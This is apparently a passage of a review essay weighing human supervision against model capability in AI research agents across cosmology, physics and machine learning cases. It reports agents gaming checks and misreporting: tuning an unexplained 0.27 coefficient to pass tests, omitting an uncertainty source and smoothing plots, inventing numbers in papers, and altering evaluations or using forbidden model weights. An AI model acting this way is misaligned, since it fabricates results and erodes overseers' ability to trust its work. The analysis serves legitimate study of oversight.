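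The agent had multiplied the extra term by 0.27, giving e^(−*x*)(1 + 0.27*x*), or about 1 − 0.73*x* for small *x*. In an otherwise correct program, that factor would bring back most of the double counting. Since 0.27 improved the match, it was presumably cancelling an error elsewhere in the code, and Nguyen concluded the same.

All the oracle tests passed. The physicist then set the coefficient to zero and found that the errors rose above 1% even in the spectra without line-of-sight distortions. The physicist also asked whether 0.27 appeared anywhere in CLASS-PT. The agent correctly answered that it did not, but had not raised the question itself. The agent then went back to the CLASS-PT source code, put the direction-dependent damping inside the loop over angles and removed the coefficient. The episode took 50 minutes.

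Setting the coefficient to zero could not alone have shown whether it was correct, because the coefficient in the correct formula is 1, and setting that to zero would also make the results worse. The test shows that the output depends on a number, but somebody still has to ask whether the theory contains that number. The question about CLASS-PT addressed this more directly.

It is also unclear why the tests at other parameter points missed the problem. Nguyen says these tests were active from the start of the project, the tuned value would give wrong predictions at any other cosmology, and it passed every oracle test. If all three are true, the tests at other points must have not covered the affected spectra, not yet run on the new code, or allowed errors large enough to hide the effect. The last is plausible because the wiggles are only a few percent of the whole spectrum, so the error from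 damping them badly can fall within a 1% tolerance. If so, the team needed a separate test of the wiggles, and more parameter points with the same tolerance might not have helped.

### Right numbers and right reasons

Nguyen argues that the wrong structure and the tuned value came from the same weakness. The agent checked whether its numbers matched, while the physicist also checked whether the mechanism behind them made sense. Nguyen calls the physicist's ability "explanatory agency", which means asking, unprompted, whether an explanation is right and defending the answer.

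Even when a program's numbers are right, the reasons behind them matter, largely because people can use a correct reason to judge how far to trust the numbers in cases nobody has tested. Cosmologists do use programs with no physics inside. Kobayashi and Akitsu mention two for this calculation that rely on emulators, neural networks that imitate a slower program. But the makers of an emulator fit it over a range of parameters, and its users know that it is an approximation. The agent had tuned 0.27 to one cosmology and put it inside a formula that users would take for physics.

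Two curves can pass through the same point with different slopes, so a coefficient tuned to give the right value at one cosmology may still give the wrong derivative there. Tuning could therefore have damaged the derivatives that CLAX-PT was written to provide, even while every comparison of values looked fine. The derivatives did need fixes after the first release, but 0.27 had been removed by then and was not the cause. Nguyen does not count those fixes among the 15 events.

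Agreement with CLASS-PT is also a limited test because CLASS-PT makes approximations of its own. *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* (2026) compares it with a new program that applies direction-dependent damping throughout. Their results differ by less than 1% in the spectrum averaged over all directions, but by up to 4% in the spectra that describe how clustering varies with direction. Much of the difference comes from how the two programs damp the wiggles and separate them from the smooth part of the curve.

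An agent that had implemented the fuller calculation could therefore have failed a test requiring agreement with CLASS-PT to within 1%, and changing the code to pass would have made the physics less exact. The practical harm may be small, because other adjustable terms usually absorb the difference when researchers fit the model to data. But a reference program shows only what its particular approximations produce. Kobayashi and Akitsu also checked their program against brute-force numerical integration, which avoids inheriting another program's numerical shortcuts, though it still tests only whether they solved their chosen equations correctly.

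The same comparison in *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* shows how to remove a discrepancy for the right reason. The cosmologist first gave both programs the same method of separating out the wiggles, then the same approximations for the damping, which reduced the differences to about 0.3%. Three smaller causes accounted for the rest, down to the level of numerical noise. Each adjustment corresponded to something one program did and the other did not, whereas the agent's 0.27 reduced a discrepancy without corresponding to anything in the theory or the reference program.

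Nguyen does not think every field has this gap. In Nguyen's view, the measured structure is the whole target in protein structure prediction, so a prediction that matches it is correct. That seems right for any one protein, but a method can match the proteins in a test set for reasons that do not carry over to new ones, so the choice of test cases matters there too.

### Did the protocol make the difference?

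In the paper's abstract, Nguyen credits three practices with catching what the oracle tests missed: testing at varied parameter points, keeping shared changelogs that revealed stalled work, and banning unphysical patches. The body gives each practice weaker support than the abstract implies.

The varied tests did not catch the tuned value. The changelog did not reveal that the agent was stuck, and Nguyen says it could not have shown this kind of stagnation. The rule against fudge factors did not stop the agent from adding one, though it may have prompted the physicist to look for one. Nguyen describes setting the coefficient to zero as a way of applying the rule, but this check was improvised rather than required.

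The physicist's knowledge of the subject resolved both failures. That expertise was not part of the written protocol. Nguyen's phrase "supervision design" covers both the expertise and the protocol, which makes the result sound easier to reproduce than it is.

Some of this expertise could become part of the protocol. Nguyen proposes that before accepting any change, the system should automatically set each tuned coefficient to a limiting value and rerun the tests. The agent would also have to say which physical quantity each new parameter represents. These steps might well have caught the value 0.27, since the agent could answer the physicist's question once asked. A rule that would have found the flaw in the program's structure is harder to write. The system can call in an expert after ten bad sessions, but the expert still has to know about anisotropic damping to find the flaw.

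On the other hand, the 33 lost sessions are probably this case's best evidence that protocol matters. The physicist had the necessary knowledge all along, but the hands-off arrangement kept it from reaching the agent. An earlier review could have given the agent that knowledge without a more expert supervisor or a better model.

In a roughly comparable project, Mishra-Sharma used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program that predicts the afterglow of the Big Bang. The program was apparently CLAX, which CLAX-PT extends. The protocol was similar, with a changelog and tests against an established program called CLASS, but Mishra-Sharma was working outside the field and sometimes checked progress on a phone while queuing for coffee.

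In a few days, the agent's program came within 1% of CLASS across its various outputs, but it did not match CLASS well enough in every regime for production use. For a while the agent tested at only one parameter point, and it spent hours on bugs that, in Mishra-Sharma's judgment, a cosmologist would have spotted instantly. These problems fit the view that expertise saves time and catches errors. But the two projects had different tasks, and the agent with an expert supervisor also lost 33 sessions, so comparing them cannot show how much expertise helped.

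The case provides even less evidence about model capability. Nguyen used both Sonnet and Opus models, but the table of events does not record which model was running when each error occurred. A stronger model might have chosen the right branch of CLASS-PT at the start, or checked where 0.27 came from. Nguyen doubts that scaling alone would produce these abilities but leaves the question open, and nobody reran the project with another model.

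Later work with newer models also does not settle whether supervision matters more than capability. *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* used Claude models up to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 for computations in a harder version of the same theory, which also includes the next correction. That project took around 50 sessions, close to Nguyen's 57, but more than 8,000 prompts, or about 160 per session. The models were better and a cosmologist who specializes in the field directed them closely, so the success could be due to either. The paper does not report how many errors the models made.

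Nguyen acknowledges that the study covers a single project and has other limits. The physicist never saw a case in which human intuition was wrong or slower than the agent, but there was little chance of seeing one because the physicist intervened only when the agent was stuck. Because the transcripts were lost, nobody can reconstruct what the agent cost to run. Nguyen also did not test whether the agent needed the physics concept itself or just a pointer to the right part of the code, and proposes follow-up experiments to find out.

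Given these limits, the case doesn't support Nguyen's claim that a fully autonomous system, such as the astrophysics agent Denario, would have published the tuned value without question. That could happen, but Nguyen didn't test such a system on this problem, and one could include an automatic check for unexplained coefficients.

The case gives some support to one of the three possible meanings of "supervision matters more", the claim about what explains a project's failures. According to the log, the most serious failures came from errors that the tests missed and a person helped correct. This is good evidence that this agent needed more than oracle tests, but it cannot show that supervision explains the failures better than capability does.

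Nguyen also concludes that improving the protocol was "the more direct path to reliability" in this project, but the case does not test which improvement yields more. The escalation trigger seems to offer a large benefit for little effort, since it needs only a rule and some of the physicist's time, but its saving of 26 sessions was estimated afterwards.

This case is one encouraging example of supervision making up for an agent's limits. With expert help, an agent that could not find its own worst mistakes still produced a program that agreed closely with CLASS-PT. The physicist did only a small part of the work, measured by session time. However, the agent had an established program to copy and a supervisor who knew the theory, and Nguyen did not measure how many errors remained in the accepted code.

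## Other case reports from machine learning, physics and drug discovery

Nguyen could not tell whether the stuck agent needed a physics concept or just a push in a new direction. Other researchers have also logged the input they gave their agents, and their records help distinguish between these two possibilities.

### A plateau that ended when the rules changed

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave one agent about ten weeks to improve the design of a vision transformer, a neural network that classifies pictures. These networks usually compare different parts of a picture with each other, but this one could compare only channels, each of which records one learned feature across the whole picture. Most published recipes assume the usual design, so the agent could not simply copy one.

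The agent changed one thing at a time, trained the network and kept the change if accuracy rose. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy went from 69.7% to 95.1% over the first 42 experiments. The first change accounted for 21.4 points of the gain, and the last 29 experiments added about one point in total.

The researchers then gave the agent tools for searching the literature. Eight of the next 21 experiments succeeded, compared with six of the previous 29, and accuracy reached 96.6%. The share of experiments that changed the network's code, not only its settings, rose from 5% over the first 42 experiments to 76%. Because the underlying model had not changed, Safdar and Saadeldin concluded that in this run the workflow was "at least as consequential as agent capability".

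But when the researchers added the literature tools, they also authorised the agent to edit code and rewrote its brief. The new brief encouraged new mechanisms and required every proposal to cite earlier work or declare that it had none to cite. An agent that has just been allowed to edit code will probably edit more of it, whether or not it reads any papers. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge this problem. They attribute the shift to the agent's wider range of actions in the main text, but to the citation rule in an appendix.

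All three changes were to the workflow, so their overlap matters most to a laboratory deciding which one to copy. A more basic problem is that the study ran only one model, so it can't compare the effect of changing the workflow with the effect of using a more capable model. A stronger model might have left the plateau without the workflow changes.

Later interventions also achieved less. For the last phase, on the much larger ImageNet dataset, the brief called for bold structural ideas and listed five examples. The agent tried versions of all five, but only two of its 18 changes succeeded, and they added 0.26 points. In its notes the agent told itself to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another small variation on its last success. The keep-or-discard rule rewards small, safe changes, which may explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it because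 the brief explicitly called for bold ones.

The rule also accepted improvements too small to trust. One change the agent kept raised accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, equal to one image if the agent used CIFAR-10's standard test set of 10,000. The researchers did not repeat every accepted experiment, so some improvements may be due to chance.

### A push without directions

For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) logged every message they sent to an agent over 25.5 hours. They had trained small language models to follow hidden rules, for example about which cars to buy, and wanted an automated investigator that could work out each rule, partly by examining the model's internals. The agent, Claude Code, wrote and tested 78 versions of this investigator for about $600.

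People gave the agent 22 inputs, 15 of which dealt with setup, permissions, restarts and record-keeping. Three concerned code that the researchers had written, one enforced a rule, and three suggested a research direction. Zhong and colleagues conclude that none of the inputs pointed the agent towards any of the nine advances they list.

But the list overstates the agent's contribution. The first advance is the starting version, and the researchers had chosen its two sources of information because both had done well in their earlier tests. The second added RelP, a way of measuring which inputs drive a model's decision. RelP had already done well in the researchers' own comparison, and they had to let the agent edit shared files before it could use the method. The last is a bug fix that left the main score unchanged.

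The most useful message to the agent was to "try more radical approaches", sent after 21 experiments with little progress. The agent responded by having the program generate candidate rules, and this version was the first to beat RelP on the main development test. However, the researchers had also rewritten the testing software to run five times faster, and the agent used it from experiment 22 onwards, so the message and the faster feedback came at about the same time. A later call for "ground-breaking ideas from first principle" led to four and a half hours of experiments that all made the score worse.

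In the cosmology project, a general prompt apparently failed. The difference may be that the agent in *Pando* could try many unrelated ideas and score each one in minutes, so a general prompt had a fair chance of helping, whereas the cosmology agent needed one particular fact.

The agent also noticed that the same code could score 83.5% on one run and 77.3% on the next, and switched to a larger test without anyone telling it to. But the final improvement was modest. In the car-buying task, the best investigator predicted 82.7% of decisions correctly, compared with 80.7% for RelP alone, and the margins of error overlap.

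### Babysitting, and advice that agents ignored

*Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a project at Nokia Bell Labs in which agents built systems that take a report of a telephone network fault and find documents about the same fault or its solution. The agents' best system put a correct document first 34% of the time, compared with 38% for the best system built by people. The agents' project took 10 weeks and the human one about 10 months, but the agents started with data, code and tests that people had already prepared.

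Much of the supervision was what Min and colleagues call "babysitting". Agents went idle despite instructions to "never stop", and some repeated experiments they had already done. One open model, GPT-OSS, often explained how to start a team of agents instead of starting it. The researchers eventually wrote a short script that restarted the agent whenever it stopped, and this worked better than any instruction. The script is part of the scaffold, and it replaced supervision that required no expertise.

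Getting agents to use what people knew was a harder problem. In some runs, the documentation described the techniques behind the best human system, including combining several models and re-ranking the first set of results, but no agent tried any of them. The agent that Safdar and Saadeldin studied also did not pursue several directions named in its brief until people prompted it, though it took up the five examples once the brief demanded bold ideas. A rule that forces agents to act on expert knowledge may work better than just documenting it, although two cases are weak evidence.

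Min and colleagues also report that the choice of model hardly affected the best result. The top runs of the three models they used scored 0.343, 0.338 and 0.335, where 1 would mean a correct document came first every time. But two single-agent runs of the same model, Cursor's Composer 2.5, scored 0.343 and 0.274. These runs were meant to differ in the documentation about human techniques, but the agent did not use it. If one model varies that much between runs, a handful of runs is too few to detect a moderate difference between models.

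The scaffold may have mattered more than Min and colleagues acknowledge, since all three teams of agents scored lower than each of the five agents that worked alone. But the teams also started from a different text-processing network, so teamwork may not be the cause. Min and colleagues warn that they did not control these comparisons.

### A physicist who checked every step

Agents in machine learning usually get a score that shows whether a change helped. Theoretical physics has fewer such scores, so the supervisor does more of the checking. In *vibe physics*, Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation over two weeks in December 2025.

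Physicists use a number called the C-parameter to describe the shape of the debris from electron-positron collisions. At one value of the C-parameter, the standard approximations predict a spike that is not physically real. The project produced a formula that removes the spike, and *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026) presents it as the first complete treatment of its kind.

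Schwartz, a Harvard professor, first asked the leading models to write the whole paper from one prompt, and all of them failed. In the supervised attempt, Schwartz gave Claude only typed instructions, never edited its files and never pasted in hand calculations. The project took 110 drafts and 51,248 messages, and Schwartz estimates 50 to 60 hours of human oversight. The failed one-prompt attempts make this case closer to a controlled comparison than most, but the supervised run also had far more attempts and a detailed plan of 102 tasks, so the comparison does not isolate what Schwartz's knowledge of physics added.

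Claude produced a professional-looking full draft in three days. Schwartz read it closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. One plot should have shown the uncertainty from three sources, but Claude had left out one source because its uncertainty seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better.

The most serious error was in the central formula, which Claude had carried over from a different physical system without adapting it. Everything later in the paper depended on that formula. The prompt that fixed the error was two sentences long, but Schwartz needed hours to establish that the formula was wrong. Counting interventions, or the words in them, would leave out nearly all of that work.

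Schwartz did have a written protocol, an instruction file that banned phrases such as "for consistency", which can hide a skipped step, and required Claude to show the calculation or admit that it did not know. Schwartz says such files help a little "but not enough". Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. They caught real errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms and Schwartz had to find them. I think this is the clearest sign in these cases that expertise can matter even with a reasonable protocol.

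Some of that expertise could still go into a protocol. Claude did not know which standard checks to run, but it could usually do one in about five minutes once Schwartz named it, so the next project could start with a list of these checks.

Schwartz, who supervised the project, thinks capability mattered too, and says that no set of prompts could have got Claude through such a project three months earlier. Nobody tested this by rerunning the project with an older model, but if Schwartz is right, an expert cannot make up for a model that is too weak. Schwartz also doesn't expect supervisors to keep their advantage. *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that Schwartz predicted in March 2026 that AI will "keep getting better and better at physics" and that humans will not.

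Supervisors make mistakes as well. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments at an X-ray facility in which the researchers logged errors by both people and agents. The lead agent introduced 45% to 61% of the errors and caught 41% to 48%. The human supervisor once supplied the wrong data folder and once gave a value that was off by a factor of ten, and the agents caught both mistakes.

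Errors that the person caught in someone else's work made up 18% of all corrections in two of the experiments and 8% in the third. The person fixed only one error directly. A mistyped folder counts the same as a mistake that would have ruined the experiment, so these shares understate or overstate the person's value depending on which errors were serious. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

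### Cases with less supervision

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have LLMs turn an idea into a machine learning paper with as little human help as possible. Three of the four attempts failed.

One failed attempt was meant to combine a planning method with a model of an unpredictable environment. Training was so slow that it finished less than 1% of its steps in an hour, so the coding agent replaced the planning method, which was the point of the project, with something simpler. The test environment was also so easy that both the new method and the standard one got perfect scores. An AI evaluator in the system noticed both problems, so this check did not need a person. In another attempt, an agent reported that its method matched the standard one, which was performing at less than 10% of its published level.

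The researchers had sent the ideas to scientists whose papers had inspired them, and these experts foresaw some of the trouble. One warned that the planning project would be expensive and hard to build, but the system never addressed this. Another had already tried the main idea of a different project and found that it could lose fine detail needed for control. As in the cosmology project, expert knowledge was available but did not change what the agent did.

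The fourth attempt produced a paper about why one method fails to detect attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Even in this attempt, a person had to point out unusable output that the system had missed, and people toned down the paper's claims. Trehan and Chopra changed their system between attempts, and the four ideas were not equally difficult, so one success in four does not measure how often any particular system succeeds. Their agents also ran on models from 2025.

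The developers of The AI Scientist filtered its output. At one stage, according to Trehan and Chopra, researchers picked three promising ideas out of 40 that the system had generated. Schwartz similarly complains that people run hundreds or thousands of trials with a group of autonomous systems, including Denario, and call the best one interesting.

A more recent case suggests that some physics now needs little guidance. *It Got to My Field*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, describes how Anthropic staff used the company's Claude Science platform to solve a problem that the blog had named as a challenge for AI. The work cost about $1,000. Supervision should matter least on problems like this one, because earlier papers had laid out a clear recipe for the calculation and the answer was easy to verify. The blog's author doubts that the platform could have solved it six months earlier.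 But the author had not seen the logs, so the information about how much guidance the platform received comes from Anthropic. The company had also paid the author to write about the result.

In drug discovery, people still do most of the physical work. Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People chose the disease and ran the cell experiments. Robin proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do so. It then analysed the data and proposed the next round of experiments, which led to ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug.

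Google's Co-Scientist likewise starts from a research goal written by a scientist. In its work on acute myeloid leukaemia, specialists chose which of its suggested drugs to test, and people tested them on cells. A bad suggestion was therefore likely to waste laboratory time but not to produce a false finding. The experiments could not show whether a drug works in patients, and because specialists chose the drugs, the results do not show how good the system's unfiltered suggestions were.

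### What people contributed

The table compares the five cases with the fullest records. "Discipline" means keeping the agent working and making it follow good research habits.

| Case | Goals and limits | Subject knowledge | Discipline | Rejection of bad results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safdar and Saadeldin | The question, a ban on the usual design, and three phases | Five example directions | Rules on citing sources and reading the log | Mostly automatic, by accuracy |
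| Zhong and colleagues | A score to improve | Two methods to start from | Restarts and reminders to record results | Mostly automatic, though people blocked one idea that broke the rules |
| Min and colleagues | A score to improve and areas to search | Techniques that the agents ignored | A script that restarted the agent | Mostly automatic, by score |
| Schwartz | A problem with a known method | Standard checks and the fault in the central formula | Small tasks with written summaries | The physicist, with help from other models |
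| Trehan and Chopra | The fields and the final choice of ideas | Experts' warnings, which had little effect | Logs and a shared settings file | People ended failed runs and toned down claims |

Many of the logged interventions were to keep the agent disciplined, which people found the easiest part of supervision to automate. A script can restart an idle agent, and a better model may not go idle at all. So a long list of interventions is weak evidence that an agent will continue to need human supervision.

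The reports mention subject knowledge less often, but the results of the physics projects depended on it. The machine learning projects needed little of it because a score separated good changes from bad ones. However, a score does not show whether the agent is searching in the right place, and agents in two of the three scored projects stayed close to ideas that had already worked.

People chose the goal in every case, so these cases cannot show how agents would do with goals of their own. It also means people had already excluded problems they thought agents could not handle. Schwartz, for example, deliberately chose a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student, with a method that was understood and steps an expert could check.

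### Why case reports can mislead

Researchers are more likely to write up a project that worked. Schwartz mentions later attempts at other ambitious problems, most of which fail, but the detailed account is of a project that succeeded. Trehan and Chopra are unusual in describing their failures at length.

The people who supervise an agent also tend to write the record of its work, and they decide what counts as an intervention. Safdar and Saadeldin give what they call a complete list of nine interventions. In an appendix, they add to this one to two hours a day of "passive oversight" during active phases, when someone watched for failures and unblocked the agent. If there were 50 such days, the oversight would total 50 to 100 hours, at least as much time as Schwartz spent on a project that nobody would call autonomous.

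Some of the accounts come from interested parties. Anthropic published Schwartz's account, and the developers of Robin and Co-Scientist reported on their own systems. The accounts may still be accurate, and Schwartz is frank about Claude's faults, but a company has little reason to publicise a project in which its model wasted an expert's time.

The most important bias for judging trust is that these reports include only the errors that someone found, as did the cosmology project's log. Schwartz checked every step and reported a long series of errors. A researcher who had accepted the first draft would have reported a finished paper after three days and no errors. An agent can therefore look worse under close supervision than under light supervision, even when its work is the same. None of these reports measures the error rate among accepted results, which would require an independent check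 of the work that supervisors accepted.

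## Experiments that change the amount and timing of human involvement

Unlike case reports, a few experiments have run one system on the same tasks while changing when people step in or how much they tell it.

### Seven ways to supervise one system

Liu and colleagues ran AutoResearchClaw, their 23-stage research system, on ten machine learning topics under each of seven regimes, for a total of 70 runs. The topics were small comparisons of standard methods, such as ways of tuning a classifier, and the experiments were meant to finish in under ten minutes on one processor core.

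In Full-Auto, the system received no human input. In Gate-Only, it received input at three checkpoints, and CoPilot added input on the choice of hypothesis, the analysis of results and the paper draft. Pre-Experiment included only CoPilot's input up to the experiment design, and Post-Experiment included only CoPilot's input from the analysis of results onwards. In Thorough, the system received input at eight boundaries between phases, and in Step-by-Step it received input at all 23 stages.

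Each paper received a quality score from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as acceptance. Thirteen runs were invalid, and eleven of these stopped at the drafting stage, where the system does not write a paper if its experiments produced no usable measurements. The last column of the table shows acceptance recalculated over all ten topics.

| Regime | Points of input | Valid runs | Mean quality of valid runs | Acceptance among valid runs | Accepted out of ten topics |
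|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Gate-Only | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
| Post-Experiment | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |
| CoPilot | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a share of valid runs, which makes regimes with many failed runs look better. Over all ten topics, CoPilot's acceptance rate falls from 87.5% to 70%, compared with 50% for Step-by-Step and 20% for Full-Auto. If invalid runs were scored as zero, CoPilot's lead over Step-by-Step in mean quality would shrink from 2.1 points to 0.6. Scoring them this way is harsh, because refusing to write a paper without data is the right decision, but the laboratory still ends up without a paper. On the topics where both regimes produced valid runs, CoPilot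 led by 2.16 points, so the invalid runs do not explain its higher average.

The Thorough condition included human input at eight stages but scored lower than Gate-Only, which included it at three, so more intervention was not always better. Timing also seems to have mattered. Compared with Full-Auto, early input alone raised mean quality by 0.25 points and late input alone by 1.05, but the two together raised it by 3.24.

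A plausible reason is that early and late input addressed different problems. Early input made experiments feasible, for example by cutting a design with 240 combinations to 60. Late input kept the paper's claims in line with its measurements. Both are needed because planning an experiment well doesn't prevent exaggerated claims in the paper, and careful editing can't make up for data that nobody collected.

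Ten topics are too few to be confident about most of these differences. Post-Experiment runs received no input until the results were in, so their experiments should have gone as they did in Full-Auto. But Post-Experiment had six valid runs, compared with eight in Full-Auto. Unless the late input stopped some runs, that difference is due to chance, and CoPilot and Step-by-Step also differ by only two accepted papers. Zhu and colleagues had 20 runs per condition in their own test of human oversight, and they still treat the patterns in how the parts of oversight interact as exploratory.

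### Scripted supervisors and automatic graders

Liu and colleagues scripted the expert input for AutoResearchClaw's runs instead of using a live supervisor, and they used the same text in each regime at the stages it covered. This isolates timing well, because the supervisor's skill and fatigue cannot differ between regimes. But it leaves out most of what makes supervision difficult, including noticing that something is wrong.

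Most of the 23 interventions in the Step-by-Step regime were simple approvals. Schwartz, by contrast, read every step of a physics calculation closely and found an error in the central formula. The Step-by-Step regime did not test this kind of close expert review, so its result gives no reason to think that such review makes research worse.

Liu and colleagues suggest that approvals at unimportant stages "add noise without information". But if every regime delivered the same text at the stages it covered, Step-by-Step received everything that CoPilot received, plus 17 approvals. It is hard to see why approvals with no content would lower quality by two points. The approvals may have had a side effect on the software, or the difference may be partly chance.

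The finished papers show that the approvals involved little checking. Liu and colleagues audited 20 papers from Full-Auto and Step-by-Step. All 20 had the abstract in the wrong place, 16 included the same figure twice, and nine contained stray text from the system's store of lessons from earlier runs. Anyone who read a draft before approving it would probably have noticed these errors.

The number of interventions is also uncertain. The paper's table gives 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but its text gives 19 and 29. CoPilot can add pauses when the system's confidence is low, which might explain part of the discrepancy. The difference matters because Liu and colleagues present CoPilot as the more efficient regime. Step-by-Step needed nearly four times as many interventions as CoPilot according to the table, but only about one and a half times as many according to the text.

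The grading may also have favored CoPilot. For the one topic that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, the quality scores came from stage 20, the system's own final quality review, where CoPilot also delivers scripted input. If the other scores came from there too, part of CoPilot's advantage may be that this input helped the system score higher in its own review.

A separate test graded the experiments rather than the finished papers, and its graders were more independent. Two AI reviewers inspected the code, logs and conclusions for 25 topics, and a human expert graded a subset. On a scale from 0 to 1, CoPilot scored 0.648 and Full-Auto 0.596, a gain of about 9%. Most of the gain came from the analysis of results, and the share of credit for running the code barely changed. In the test of full papers, CoPilot's mean score was 80% higher than Full-Auto's. The scales are different, but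 the contrast suggests that the scripted input improved the papers more than the research behind them.

That test also compared scaffolds. Sakana AI's The AI Scientist-v2, using the same model (GPT-5.3-codex), scored 0.419. AutoResearchClaw without human input scored 0.177 higher, a difference more than three times the gain from adding CoPilot's input. Neither test tried a different model within AutoResearchClaw, so they cannot show how the effect of supervision compares with that of model capability.

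### What the number check caught and missed

AutoResearchClaw rejects a draft if its reported results do not match the registry of numbers from its experiments. To test this check's effect, Liu and colleagues removed it and ran the ten topics again without human input. They made three attempts at each topic and kept the one with the highest score.

Three of the ten papers reached the acceptance threshold with the check, and five did without it. People audited those five and found that three contained values that appeared in no record of the experiments. The number of accepted papers without invented values therefore fell from three to two. Without the check, at least 60% of the accepted papers had errors, and the other two could have had other faults.

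The grader accepted all three papers that contained invented numbers, so a high quality score is weak evidence that a paper is correct. The same is true of the scores in the seven-regime test, even though that system included the number check.

Keeping the best of three attempts also raised the complete system's mean score to 5.62, compared with 4.03 for single runs in Full-Auto. This exceeded Step-by-Step's 5.19 without any human input. Each run costs about $3 to $15 in model use, so a laboratory might do better to repeat a run than to pay someone to approve 23 stages without reading them. But only three of the ten selected papers were accepted, compared with five under Step-by-Step, and choosing papers by their score also favors those the grader overrates.

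The number check has a more basic limit, which showed up in a run on cross-validation. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will perform on new data by repeatedly holding back part of the existing data. The system planned to compare eight ways of doing this, but all eight produced zero bias and zero variance. The zeros were real outputs of the program, so they matched the registry and passed the check, even though they could not show which method was better.

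An automatic test did flag the identical results and the lack of variance, but the run continued and the system wrote a paper. A rule that stops the run after such a warning would have been enough here, without an expert. The final quality review did at least give the paper a 4, which is below the acceptance threshold.

Under CoPilot, the scripted input told the system to check that the methods gave different results, to keep the slowest one within the time limit and to claim nothing that was not in the logs. The system then compared nine procedures, found differences between them and scored 8. This is good evidence that a specific instruction can prevent a specific failure. But the instructions match the failure closely, and if their author had already seen the failed run, they were written with hindsight that a supervisor of new research would not have.

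### Single interventions, and supervision by software

Two other groups have tested human input on their own systems, on a much smaller scale. *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PaperClaw, which takes a project from a field of study to a finished paper and lets a person redirect it at any stage. The group used Claude to compare one autonomous paper with one that a person had helped to refine. The table gives overall scores of 6.5 and 7.0, but the text reports a tie at 7.0.

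Both papers scored 7.0 for soundness and 7.5 for experimental rigour. The person's paper scored higher mainly on clarity, at 8.0 compared with 7.1. But the papers were on different topics, so the person may not have caused that difference.

Ye and colleagues conclude that human steering mainly helps when an autonomous run stalls. Their evidence is another autonomous draft, which contained no measured results and scored 3.0. Nobody then steered that run to see whether it would recover, so this comparison does not test their conclusion. The conclusion is still plausible, and it fits Nguyen's experience with the agent that spent 33 sessions on the wrong structure.

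The same judge gave AutoResearchClaw's published example papers an overall score of 4.3, far below the 7.27 that CoPilot received in its developers' own test. The two tests may have scored different papers, and Ye and colleagues were assessing a competitor. Still, the gap is a reason not to compare quality scores from different graders.

*RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a better design to test a single intervention. RSI-Master is a team of agents that trains a small language model to score higher on a chosen test, here AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. After the sixth recorded experiment, the best score was 23.33%. An expert reviewed the results and suggested a direction, and the agents continued from that point. Within 1.65 hours, the score reached 26.67%. The original run, which continued without the advice, stayed at 23.33% until its 12 hours ran out.

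Both runs shared the same history up to the intervention, so only luck after that point could explain the difference, and with one run of each kind, it can't be ruled out. The gain is also equivalent to only one more correct answer on a set of 30 problems. Du and colleagues interpret this as evidence of "rigorous research reasoning" by the agent that directs the others, but one extra answer is far too little to support that claim.

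Removing RSI-Master's AI reviewer had a larger effect. The reviewer checks the other agents' conclusions against the original records and recommends what to try next. Without it, the AIME score fell from 23.33% to 13.33%, and the average over seven tests fell from 54.49 to 44.67. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reports a similar result for Station, a system where several agents choose their own research directions. An AI supervisor makes each agent propose a direction and stick to it for a minimum period, and the agents must also regularly reassess their work. Without these two features, Station rediscovered 57.9% of a published paper's findings instead of 75.8%. Du and Chung removed both features together, so the supervisor's share of the effect is unclear, and they tested this on only one task.

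People can also supervise agents through rules that software enforces. RSI-Master restricts agents to a list of permitted actions and records each one. Du and colleagues added this restriction to two other scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, both running Kimi K3. Fewer submissions then broke the rules, for instance by altering the evaluation or using weights from a forbidden model. The share fell from 8.2% to 4.7% in Claude Code and from 32.9% to 10.5% in Codex. Average test scores rose in Claude Code and barely changed in Codex.

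This experiment is one of the more direct demonstrations that a protocol can reduce specification gaming without a better model. With the restriction, about one in ten of Codex's submissions still broke a rule. People rechecked every violation that an AI auditor identified, but the rates don't include any that the auditor missed.

### Instructions given before the work starts

People can also help an agent before it begins by telling it how to do the work. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps, using 60 research tasks in 11 fields. Each task has several versions of its instructions, with the same data, required outputs and scoring.

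In one task, the agent receives recordings of a changing pattern and has to predict how it will look later. The full instructions give the equation that governs the pattern, a way to represent it on a grid and the formulas for each step forward in time. The method-only version describes the general type of equation and suggests suitable families of solver. The goal-only version gives only the data and the required outputs.

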